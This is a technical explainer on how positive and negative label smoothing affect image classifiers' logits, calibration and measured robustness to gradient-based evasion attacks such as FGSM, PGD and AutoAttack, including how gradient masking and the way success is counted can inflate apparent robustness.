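# Positive and negative label smoothing and the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

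## Softened labels, evasion attacks and how success is counted

Label smoothing takes a small part of a training label's weight, which ordinarily sits entirely on the true class, and spreads it evenly over all classes. Image-recognition researchers have used it since 2015 to gain accuracy with little extra computation. Negative label smoothing, a later variant, does the opposite, giving the true class a weight above 1 and every other class a weight below 0.

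Both variants also change how a classifier performs under evasion attacks. An evasion attack makes a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that positive smoothing sharply cut the measured success of the most common attacks on image classifiers. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) reported an even larger effect for negative smoothing. However, a low success rate may mean either that the model has few adversarial examples within the range of changes the attack can make, or that it has plenty and the attack fails to find them.

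### One formula for both kinds of smoothing

An image classifier with K classes computes a raw score for each class, its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

Here z_k is the logit of class k and p_k is its probability. Training compares the probabilities with a target q using the cross-entropy loss, −Σ q_k log p_k. The target is usually a one-hot label, with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The loss then reduces to −log p of the true class, which approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. For any target q, the derivative of the loss with respect to z_k is p_k − q_k.

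Label smoothing leaves all of this in place and changes only the target:

target = (1 − α) × one-hot label + α/K

The smoothing factor α sets the strength of the smoothing. Suppose there are three classes (dog, cat and deer) and a picture of a dog, whose one-hot label is (1, 0, 0). With α = 0.3, the dog entry becomes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the other two become 0.1, which gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With α = −0.3, the dog entry becomes 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2 and the other two become −0.1, which gives (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). The entries add up to 1 in both cases, but the second label is not a probability distribution because it has negative entries. The model's outputs still pass through the softmax and stay between 0 and 1, and the label values outside that range are used only to compute the loss.

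Suppose the network's logits for this picture are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives about 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.09 for deer. The cross-entropy is then 0.41 with the one-hot label, 0.71 with α = 0.3 and 0.11 with α = −0.3. Positive smoothing adds to the loss when cat and deer get too little probability, while negative smoothing subtracts from it for the same low probabilities. No softmax output can reach the negative-smoothing target of 1.2 for dog, so a more extreme prediction always lowers the loss. The next section covers how this affects the logits.

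The strength of smoothing varies widely between experiments. A common setting is α = 0.1, but Fu and colleagues ran most of their tests at α = 0.9. With ten classes, α = 0.9 gives the true class a target of 0.19 and each other class a target of 0.09. Struppek and colleagues used α = 0.1 for positive smoothing and α = −0.05 for negative smoothing.

### What the two methods were for

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), as one of several improvements to an image-recognition network. They argued that no finite set of logits can match one-hot labels exactly. The loss keeps falling as the true class's logit pulls away from the rest, so training encourages ever larger gaps. They expected this to cause overfitting, because full confidence on the training images need not carry over to new ones, and to make the network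 less able to adapt, because it has become too sure of its predictions. With α = 0.1 on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, smoothing lowered the error by about 0.2 percentage points, a modest gain for almost no extra computation.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced negative label smoothing in *To Smooth or Not?*, where they extended the formula to factors below zero and asked which α works best when some training labels are wrong. They argued that label noise already acts as a kind of smoothing. If there are two classes and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the labels on many similar pictures of the first class average (0.8, 0.2), the same result as smoothing clean labels with α = 0.4. Positive smoothing then blurs the labels further, and a negative factor undoes some of the blur.

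For two classes with an equal flip rate e in both directions, Wei and colleagues derived the factor that cancels the noise:

α = (α* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

where α* is the factor that would work best on clean labels. If α* is 0 and e is 0.2, the formula gives α ≈ −0.67. A label for the first class then becomes about (1.33, −0.33), and the average over correct and flipped labels comes back to (1, 0). The sign of the best factor depends on how the noise compares with α*: it is positive when e is below α*/2 and negative above it. Their experiments on several benchmarks showed the same shift from positive to negative as the noise increased.

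Neither positive nor negative label smoothing was introduced as a defence against evasion attacks. Even Struppek and colleagues mainly studied a different threat, model inversion, in which an attacker uses a face-recognition model to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. They tested adversarial examples in an appendix. Any robustness is therefore a side effect that does not follow from the original reasoning for either method.

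### Attacks within a budget

An attack needs a limit, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. Digital images usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, so 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers write the budget as ε and call this kind of limit an L∞ bound. It limits how much each value can change, but not how many values change. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept changes to 16 units or fewer in most of their experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

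Changes this small can matter because an image has so many values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the sum grows by about 4.7 when m is 0.001 and ε is 8/255. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

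The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues built on this reasoning, works in one step:

1. Compute the cross-entropy loss L for the image x and its true class y.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether an increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every value by the full budget in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

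FGSM takes one backward pass through the network. It is exact for logistic regression but approximate for deep networks, where the gradient at the starting image may not predict the loss at the end of the step well. Carlini and Wagner stressed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM is designed for speed rather than to find the best possible adversarial example. Withstanding FGSM is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust.

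Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the signed step with a smaller size and recomputes the gradient each time. After every step it clips each colour value back into the budget. Struppek and colleagues' version uses ten steps of 2 units and a budget of 8, so a value of 120 that moves upward every time reaches 128 after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. Some values reverse direction because the gradient changes as the image changes.

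Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same procedure but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. "Projection" means moving an image back to the nearest permitted point, which under an L∞ bound is the clipping just described. The library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD without the random start. PGD became the standard benchmark attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it that way.

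All three attacks come in two forms. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, so it raises the cross-entropy of the true class. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong class t. It lowers the cross-entropy of that class, which turns the plus sign in the update into a minus and puts t in place of y:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

Targeted success is normally harder to achieve, since only one class counts, but it can also be more informative. Kurakin and colleagues noted that untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, so they also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Struppek and colleagues chose the target class at random for each image. Targeted and untargeted attacks follow different gradients even on the same image, and a training method may weaken one far more than the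 other.

The attacker's loss is also separate from the training loss. Fu and colleagues defined the attack's cross-entropy with a one-hot label even when the attacked model had been trained on smoothed labels. Smoothing therefore affects these attacks only by changing the trained network.

Sparse attacks limit how many pixels change but may allow each of those pixels to change a great deal, whereas FGSM, BIM and PGD may alter every pixel a little. The one-pixel attack is the extreme case, and it needs no gradients. A classifier that is robust under one kind of limit is not necessarily robust under the other.

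### Success rates and the attack that does nothing

The success rate is the share of test images on which an attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and clean error is the share that it misclassifies with no attack. Whether the success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% depends on how the researchers count images that the model already gets wrong.

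If an untargeted attack counts as successful whenever the model's answer differs from the true class, an attack that returns every image unchanged can still have a success rate above zero. For a model that misclassifies 80 of 1,000 clean test images, that rate would be 8%, the same as the clean error.

This matters for label smoothing because smoothing changes the clean error. Struppek and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 in three ways on FaceScrub, a dataset of photographs of 530 people. Clean error was 2.85% with α = 0.1, 4.28% with hard labels and 7.87% with α = −0.05. An attack that did nothing would score almost three times as high on the negatively smoothed model as on the positively smoothed one, and a reader might conclude that negative smoothing had made the model easier to attack.

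Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks on the test data and counted an untargeted attack as successful if it prevented the model from predicting the true label. They did not state whether they first removed the images that the model already misclassified. They probably kept these images, since none of the untargeted success rates in their results is below the clean error of the model attacked. If so, the untargeted success rate minus the clean error is more informative than the success rate alone. For example, an 8% success rate on a model with 8% clean error becomes zero.

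Kurakin and colleagues instead measured accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reported clean accuracy as a baseline. Some evaluations attack only images that the model initially classifies correctly. If a model has 92% clean accuracy and an attack changes its answer on half of the images it classifies correctly, the success rate by that count is 50%, and robust accuracy is 46%. Counted over all images, the same attack has a success rate of 54%, which is 46 points above the clean error of 8%. All of these figures are correct, but success rates counted in different ways can't be compared directly.

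This problem barely affects targeted attacks. A misclassified image counts as a targeted success only if the model assigns it to the chosen class. If the DenseNet's errors (7.87% of images) were spread evenly over the 529 wrong identities, an attack that did nothing would reach a random target on about 0.015% of images.

An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, however success is counted, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

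### Gradient masking and the tests for it

FGSM, BIM and PGD all depend on gradients, so they can fail when a model's gradients are misleading or too small to guide the attack, even though adversarial examples exist within the attack's limits. This is called gradient masking. It can be unintentional, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out, so even a training method that was not designed as a defence can produce it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it.

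Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described three forms of obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for instance because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients arise from randomness in the model or its inputs. Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. Label smoothing adds no randomness and no new operation when the trained model runs, so stochastic gradients are not a plausible explanation for its effects. Plausible explanations include vanishing gradients and gradients that exist but lead an attack to a point where it can make no further progress.

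Saturation is the clearest case of a vanishing gradient. When the true class's probability is very close to 1, the gradient of its cross-entropy is very close to zero, and limited numerical precision may round it to exactly zero. An untargeted attack that uses this gradient then has no direction to follow, even if a misclassified image is nearby.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack to catch failures of this kind without hand-tuning. It combines four attacks:

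- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, built on the margin (the true class's logit minus another class's logit). The loss divides the margin by another difference of logits, so that multiplying all logits by a constant leaves it unchanged.
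- Targeted FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest change that carries the image across a decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries out changes and observes the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack combines gradient-based and gradient-free attacks to help detect gradient masking. A gradient-free attack should normally do worse than one with full access to the gradients, so a model on which it does better probably masks them. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by more than 10% for 13 of them. They presented it as a minimum test for new defences. The name can mislead in the label-smoothing literature, where the column that Fu and colleagues head "AA" contains only APGD-CE results.

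Even the full AutoAttack test can overestimate robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that combines predictions from several layers and noisy image resolutions. Under AutoAttack, the defence kept 47.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered this to 34.6%. The evaluators then crafted perturbations on a copy of the model without the component that masked its gradients, and applied them to the real model. This transfer attack lowered robust accuracy to 22.2%, and further refinements lowered it to 13.8%. The sample was only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

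Their evaluation also tested whether an attack is strong enough. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example close by, then runs the original attack, so any failure to find one must be due to the attack. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed on 60% of trials. Errors can also make an attack look too successful. In an earlier version of the same evaluation, Zhang and colleagues overstated their success because a bug let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size.

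## What the smoothing factor does to logits and features

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the effect of smoothing is easiest to see in the margins. The margin M_i is the true class's logit minus the logit of wrong class i. Fu and colleagues rewrote the smoothed cross-entropy in terms of these margins, which makes clear why positive and negative smoothing factors produce such different networks.

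### The loss in terms of margins

The negative logarithm of a softmax probability is −log p_k = log Σ exp(z_j) − z_k. Weighting these terms by the targets q_k, which add up to 1, gives the loss for one image:

L = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k q_k z_k

Adding the same number to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, so the true class's logit can be set to 0. Each wrong class then has the logit −M_i and the target α/K, and the loss becomes:

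L = (α/K) × Σ M_i + log(1 + Σ exp(−M_i))

Both sums run over the K − 1 wrong classes. The logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy with a one-hot label, and it shrinks towards zero as the margins grow. Smoothing adds the term in front of it, which is proportional to the margins and takes its sign from α.

For example, suppose there are ten classes and all nine margins are equal. The loss is then:

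| Margin | α = 0.1 | α = 0 | α = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.0004 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 9.00 | practically 0 | −4.50 |

With α = 0.1, the loss falls and then rises again. With hard labels it levels off at zero, and with α = −0.05 it keeps falling.

### Positive smoothing fixes the margin

The derivative of the loss with respect to one margin M_u is α/K − p_u, where p_u is the probability of wrong class u. For α between 0 and 1, it is zero for every margin only when every wrong class has a probability of exactly α/K. The true class then has the rest, 1 − α + α/K, which is its target. Since the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, all the margins must equal

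m = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the equilibrium margin is ln 91, or about 4.5, and the true class's probability is 0.91. With α = 0.9, the margin is only about 0.75 and the true class's probability is 0.19, which is still higher than each wrong class's 0.09.

The equilibrium margin also depends on the number of classes, so the same smoothing factor produces different logits on different datasets. With α = 0.1 and the 530 identities in FaceScrub, the margin is about 8.5, almost twice the ten-class value, although the true class's probability is still about 0.90.

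Fu and colleagues reported approximate logit ranges for networks trained with different smoothing factors. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The table lists some of their ranges beside the equilibrium margin for ten classes, a comparison they did not make.

| α | Measured logit range | Width of the range | Equilibrium margin | True-class probability at equilibrium |
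|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 to 15 | 20.00 | none | approaches 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 | 4.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 | 3.19 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

For all nine positive factors tested, the width is 3% to 12% above the equilibrium margin. A small excess is expected because a range covers the extremes of many images, while the formula describes one image that the network fits perfectly.

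The gradients p_k − q_k add up to zero across the classes, so training does not push all the logits up or down together. If the ten logits average zero and the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by m, it should be 0.9m and the others −0.1m. For α = 0.9, that gives 0.67 and −0.07, close to the measured 0.7 and −0.08.

Robustness depends on how much an image must change before its margin reaches zero, which depends on both the size of the margin and how quickly the logits change with the image. A smaller margin therefore doesn't by itself make a network easier or harder to fool. For example, dividing every logit by 6 would reduce a margin of 4.5 to 0.75, but it wouldn't change any predictions, so the same adversarial examples would still fool the network.

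### Negative smoothing has no minimum

When α is negative, the derivative α/K − p_u is below zero for every possible probability, so widening any margin lowers the loss and there is no finite equilibrium. Hard labels have no finite equilibrium either, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out when they introduced smoothing, but the hard-label loss can't fall below zero, and the pressure to widen the margins fades as the loss approaches zero. With negative smoothing, the loss has no lower limit and some of that pressure remains however wide the margins get.

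Struppek and colleagues analyzed label smoothing through the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit, p_k − q_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and q_k is its smoothed label. With smoothing factor α and K classes, this gradient is p_t − (1 − α + α/K) for the true class t and p_i − α/K for each wrong class i.

Gradient descent subtracts these values, so a negative gradient raises a logit and a positive one lowers it. With ten classes and α = 0.1, training raises the true class's logit until its probability reaches 0.91 and lowers it if the probability goes higher. With α = −0.05, the targets are 1.045 for the true class and −0.005 for the others. Even when the true class's probability is almost 1, the gradient for its logit is still −0.045, and the gradient for each of the nine other logits is 0.005. At a margin of 10, hard labels give the true class's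 logit a gradient of only about −0.0004, over a hundred times smaller than with α = −0.05.

Only the training loss applies this constant pressure. If an attacker uses the usual one-hot cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the margins grow. A later section covers the effect on untargeted attacks.

In practice, something else has to stop the growth. Struppek and colleagues trained their high-resolution face classifiers for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and cut the learning rate by a factor of 10 after epochs 75 and 90. Weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, can also limit the growth. With fixed features, the margins grow in proportion to the last layer's weights, while the penalty grows with their square and eventually outweighs the gain. This argument covers only the last layer, since earlier layers can also enlarge the features.

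A negative factor therefore does not determine how confident a network becomes. Two networks trained with α = −0.05 may have quite different margins if one trains for longer or with stronger weight decay, whereas positive smoothing would draw both towards the same margin.

Struppek and colleagues illustrated the difference with a small network that sorts points on a plane into three classes. With hard labels, the network was highly confident in most places, including far from the training points. With α = 0.05, it was highly confident only near the training points. With α = −0.05, it was highly confident everywhere except along the boundaries between classes.

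They then moved a point from one class until the network assigned it to another with more than 95% confidence. This took 763 steps with hard labels, 3,113 with positive smoothing and 53 with negative smoothing. Positive smoothing took longer partly because of the stopping rule. With three classes and α = 0.05, the true class's target is about 0.967, so 95% is close to the highest confidence that training encourages. The point could move any distance, so the test illustrates how the network's confidence changes as the input moves, not how robust the network is to small changes.

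### Starting negative smoothing gradually

Struppek and colleagues trained without smoothing for the first epochs and then made the smoothing factor gradually more negative, to keep training stable and avoid poor solutions early on. Their code for the smoothing experiments, which is on the code page for *Plug and Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022), applies such a schedule by default whenever the factor is negative. Users can replace it with their own.

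The gradients may explain why the timing matters. If a new network gives ten classes equal probabilities, α = −0.05 changes the gradient on the true class's logit only from −0.9 to −0.945. The difference becomes important once the network is confident on some images, because negative smoothing keeps enlarging their margins after training with hard labels would have almost stopped doing so. If this happens early in training, the network may enlarge logits that rest on poor features. This explanation is plausible given the gradients, but Struppek and colleagues did not test it separately.

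Starting from a pre-trained model is another way to avoid applying a negative factor to an untrained network. REAL Lab, which presented Wei and colleagues' work on noisy labels, reports in its slides that with a pre-trained model, negative smoothing worked much better than hard labels or positive smoothing on CIFAR datasets with artificial label noise.

### Tight clusters and overlapping clusters

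The last layer of a classifier computes its logits from a list of numbers called features, which the layer before it (the penultimate layer) produces. Each class has its own list of weights, and its logit is the product of the features and those weights, summed over the list. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, treated the weights as a template for the class. If x is the feature vector and w_k the template of class k, the squared distance between them is

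‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes. A higher logit therefore means the image lies closer to that class's template. Positive smoothing encourages equal logits for all the wrong classes, so it pulls each image close to its own class's template and keeps it equally far from all the others.

Müller and colleagues tested this by picking three classes, finding the plane through their templates and projecting the features onto it. On CIFAR-10, they used airplanes, automobiles and birds. A network trained with hard labels produced broad clusters, while one trained with α = 0.1 produced much tighter clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with two other architectures. Accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 86.8% with hard labels and 86.7%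 with smoothing, and on ImageNet it was 80.9% in both cases. The tighter clusters must therefore come from the smoothed targets rather than from better classification.

Smoothing also removes information about which classes an image resembles. With hard labels, Müller and colleagues saw a gradual transition between the clusters for poodles and tench (a fish), so some poodle images were measurably more tench-like than others. With smoothing, that transition almost disappeared.

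A distillation experiment on handwritten digits confirmed the loss of information. In distillation, a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error than one trained with hard labels and dropout, another regularisation method (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error (0.91% against 0.74%). The smoothed teacher's outputs carried less information about how the digits resemble one another.

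Struppek and colleagues extended the comparison to negative smoothing, using a ResNet-152 trained on faces. They plotted the features of training images from 100 people with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Training with hard labels produced recognisable clusters, some of which overlapped. Positive smoothing made the clusters tighter and moved them apart, while negative smoothing made them overlap more.

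The distances behind the plot are less clear-cut. Relative to the largest distance in each network, both kinds of smoothing increased the average distance between images of different people. Struppek and colleagues nevertheless concluded that negative smoothing moved some images closer to those of other people and made the clusters less consistent. Clusters that overlap in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot may be separate in the full feature space, so the plot can't resolve this. The negatively smoothed network still identified 91.45% of test images correctly, so most identities must remain separable in the full space.

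### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A lower error means better calibration.

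Müller and colleagues found that positive smoothing improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, calibration error fell from 0.150 with hard labels to 0.024 with α = 0.05, and on ImageNet from 0.071 to 0.035 with α = 0.1. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen after training, lowered the hard-label networks' errors to 0.021 and 0.022 without retraining. Much of the calibration gain from smoothing therefore seems to come from smaller logits.

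On face recognition, the picture was different. Struppek and colleagues measured these errors for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub:

| α | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.39% | 0.1935 |
| 0 | 94.93% | 0.0619 |
| −0.05 | 91.45% | 0.1474 |

Both kinds of smoothing made calibration worse, but probably in opposite directions. With α = 0.1, training pushes confidence towards about 90%, while the network is right more than 97% of the time, so it is likely to be underconfident. Consistent with this, the calibration error rose to 0.2476 with α = 0.2 and 0.3248 with α = 0.3, although accuracy stayed near 97%. With α = −0.05, training pushes confidence towards 100%, while more than 8% of the answers are wrong, so the network is probably overconfident.

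In five of the six combinations of architecture and dataset tested, hard labels again had the lowest error and positive smoothing the highest. The exception was DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, where the error was 0.0452 for α = 0.1, 0.1865 for hard labels and 0.1525 for α = −0.05.

Struppek and colleagues squared the gaps in their calibration measure, which gives large gaps more weight, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Müller and colleagues'. The broader disagreement probably comes from the networks they started with. Müller and colleagues' were clearly overconfident, so lowering the confidence improved calibration. Most of Struppek and colleagues' hard-label networks were already better calibrated, and α = 0.1 probably lowered their confidence too far. Positive smoothing reliably lowers confidence, but whether that improves calibration depends on how confident the network was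 before.

### What positive smoothing regularises

A 2025 account splits up the term that positive smoothing adds to the loss, (α/K) × Σ M_i, where the margin M_i is the true class's logit minus the logit of class i. If the network classifies an image correctly, all the margins are positive and the term penalises overconfidence. If a wrong class has a higher logit than the true class, its margin is negative. Widening that gap makes the smoothing term smaller, which partly offsets the usual correction.

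The logit gradients show how large this effect is. Suppose the network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class. The combined gradient pressure to shrink that class's margin over the true class is 2 with hard labels, 1.9 with α = 0.1 and 1.1 with α = 0.9. Training still corrects the error in each case, but strong smoothing removes almost half of the pressure. Negative smoothing with α = −0.05 raises it to 2.05.

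MaxSup, a variant of label smoothing built on this analysis, replaces the true class's logit in the added term with the largest logit. This changes nothing for correctly classified images, but for misclassified ones MaxSup lowers the logit of the top-scoring wrong class, which label smoothing would have supported.

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia et al., 2025) attributes this degradation to a similar imbalance. In selective classification, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, so it needs to be less confident on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Smoothing suppresses the largest logit less when the prediction is likely to be wrong, which makes mistakes harder to tell apart from correct answers. Normalising the logits after training recovered the lost performance.

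The other account uses the information bottleneck, a framework for keeping the information in an input that helps predict its label and discarding the rest. It measures this information with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the input, Y the label and T the network's output, the aim is to make I(T;Y) as large as possible while keeping I(X;T) below a chosen limit.

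Kudo (2025) proved in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* that positive smoothing solves the information bottleneck problem on the training data if identical inputs never have different labels and the network is flexible enough to produce any set of probabilities for each training input. Under these assumptions, the highest achievable I(T;Y) equals I(X;T) until both reach the total information in the labels. Training with hard labels leads to this maximum. Raising α from 0 to 1 lowers both quantities together to zero, and every solution along the way is optimal for its level of compression.

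For ten equally common classes, a label contains about 3.32 bits. Kudo's analysis treats the output as a class drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. At the optimum, this output keeps about 2.60 bits with α = 0.1 and 0.05 bits with α = 0.9. But a classifier normally picks the most probable class, which at the optimum is still the right one for any α below 1, so strong smoothing can remove most of this information without making the classifier much less accurate. Fu and colleagues' network with α = 0.9 reached 94.74% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.44% with hard labels.

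Kudo trained networks with smoothing factors from 0 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers. The results on the training images lay on the predicted line. This did not hold for CIFAR-10H, where several people had labelled each image and sometimes disagreed. Other solutions beat label smoothing there, probably because uniform smoothing ignores that some classes are easier to confuse than others.

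The theory covers only the outputs, so Kudo tested whether smoothing also removes irrelevant information from the features. He covered part of each CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit unrelated to the label and trained networks to classify the pictures. He then used a second classifier to predict the digit from the penultimate-layer features. It did much worse when the first network had used label smoothing, although smoothing had not noticeably improved accuracy on the pictures.

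Researchers have reported adversarial robustness for other information-bottleneck methods, as one might expect of networks that ignore irrelevant details. Kudo notes that label smoothing has given different results on adversarial attacks but doesn't resolve the discrepancy. His theorem doesn't extend to negative smoothing, which has no optimal output to analyse.

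## Why moderate positive smoothing weakens one-step attacks

Positive smoothing makes a network's logits smaller. The earliest explanation for its apparent robustness is that if the logits are small and change slowly as the image changes, an attacker should need a larger perturbation to make a wrong class score higher than the true one.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) credits Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) with first observing that label smoothing improved adversarial robustness. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow used it as a replacement for defensive distillation, which makes a network more robust by training it on a teacher's outputs. Label smoothing also softens the labels, but it takes less computation because it doesn't need a second network to produce them. The precedent isn't encouraging, since Carlini and Wagner's attack later broke defensive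 distillation.

### A linear model of the attack

Shafahi and colleagues turned the argument into a formula. Let M_i be the true class's margin over wrong class i, and let ∇M_i be the gradient of that margin with respect to the image, which is the difference between the gradients of the two logits. If the network were linear, the best attack would move every colour value by the full budget ε against the sign of its entry in ∇M_i. This would lower the margin by ε × ‖∇M_i‖₁, where ‖∇M_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The margin therefore reaches zero at

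ε = M_i / ‖∇M_i‖₁

The attacker needs a budget equal to the smallest of these ratios over all the wrong classes. For example, suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, the margin is 4.5 and the gradient gap (the denominator) is 450. The attacker then needs a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

This ratio can rise in three ways. The margin can grow, the logits can respond less to changes in the image, or the gradients of the two logits can point in more similar directions, so that a perturbation that lowers the true class's logit also lowers the wrong class's logit.

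On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the formula worked well for an adversarially trained network. Shafahi and colleagues predicted that the network would still classify 54.97% of test images correctly under attack, and it classified 56.22% correctly under FGSM. For an ordinary network they predicted 0%, but the result was 13.33%, and it was still 10.64% even when the attack used the logits directly instead of the cross-entropy. A single full-size step can therefore fail on images where the linear model predicts success, because real networks aren't linear over the whole budget.

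### Smaller logits are not enough

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, give a different condition, which they attribute to Shafahi and colleagues. An attack like FGSM succeeds, they write, if

ε ≥ 1 / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

where z_y is the true class's logit and z_j is the logit of a wrong class. The denominator is the same gradient gap as before, but the numerator is 1 instead of the margin. They conclude that label smoothing makes a network more robust, at least against gradient-based attacks, because it reduces the gradient gap.

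The previous section's example of dividing every logit by 6 shows the problem with this condition. The gradient gap falls from 450 to 75 and the margin shrinks by the same factor, so their ratio is still 0.01. But under Goibert and Dohmatob's condition, the required budget rises from about 0.0022 to 0.0133, which would be a sixfold gain in robustness even though every prediction stays the same. The condition therefore can't be right in general, and squeezing the logits can't add robustness by itself.

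The 1 may come from the start of their derivation, which uses probabilities instead of logits. In a confident network, the true class's probability exceeds every other by almost 1. But the denominator would then have to contain the gradients of the probabilities instead of the logits, and the probability gradients nearly vanish in such a network.

Smoothing helps only if it shrinks the gradient gap by a larger factor than the margin. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the margins on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but reduced the gradients much more. A model can therefore have both small logits and real robustness without the first causing the second.

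They then checked whether label smoothing has the same effect. On MNIST with α = 0.75, smoothing alone reduced the gradient gap, but the margin shrank so much that it cancelled the benefit, and robustness fell slightly. Under PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, networks trained with α = 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95 classified no test images correctly. Adding noise to the training images changed these results greatly, as the next section describes.

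A toy problem from Goibert and Dohmatob illustrates a change that would help. Each data point has several features, and feature j has an average of μ_j in one class and −μ_j in the other, with a standard deviation of σ_j. For a linear classifier with weights w, the accuracy under the best attack with budget ε is

Φ( (w · μ − ε‖w‖₁) / √(Σ σ_j² w_j²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Doubling all the weights doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so only their relative sizes matter. The most robust weights are proportional to

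sign(μ_j) × max(|μ_j| − ε, 0) / σ_j²

This classifier ignores any feature whose average the attacker can push to zero or beyond.

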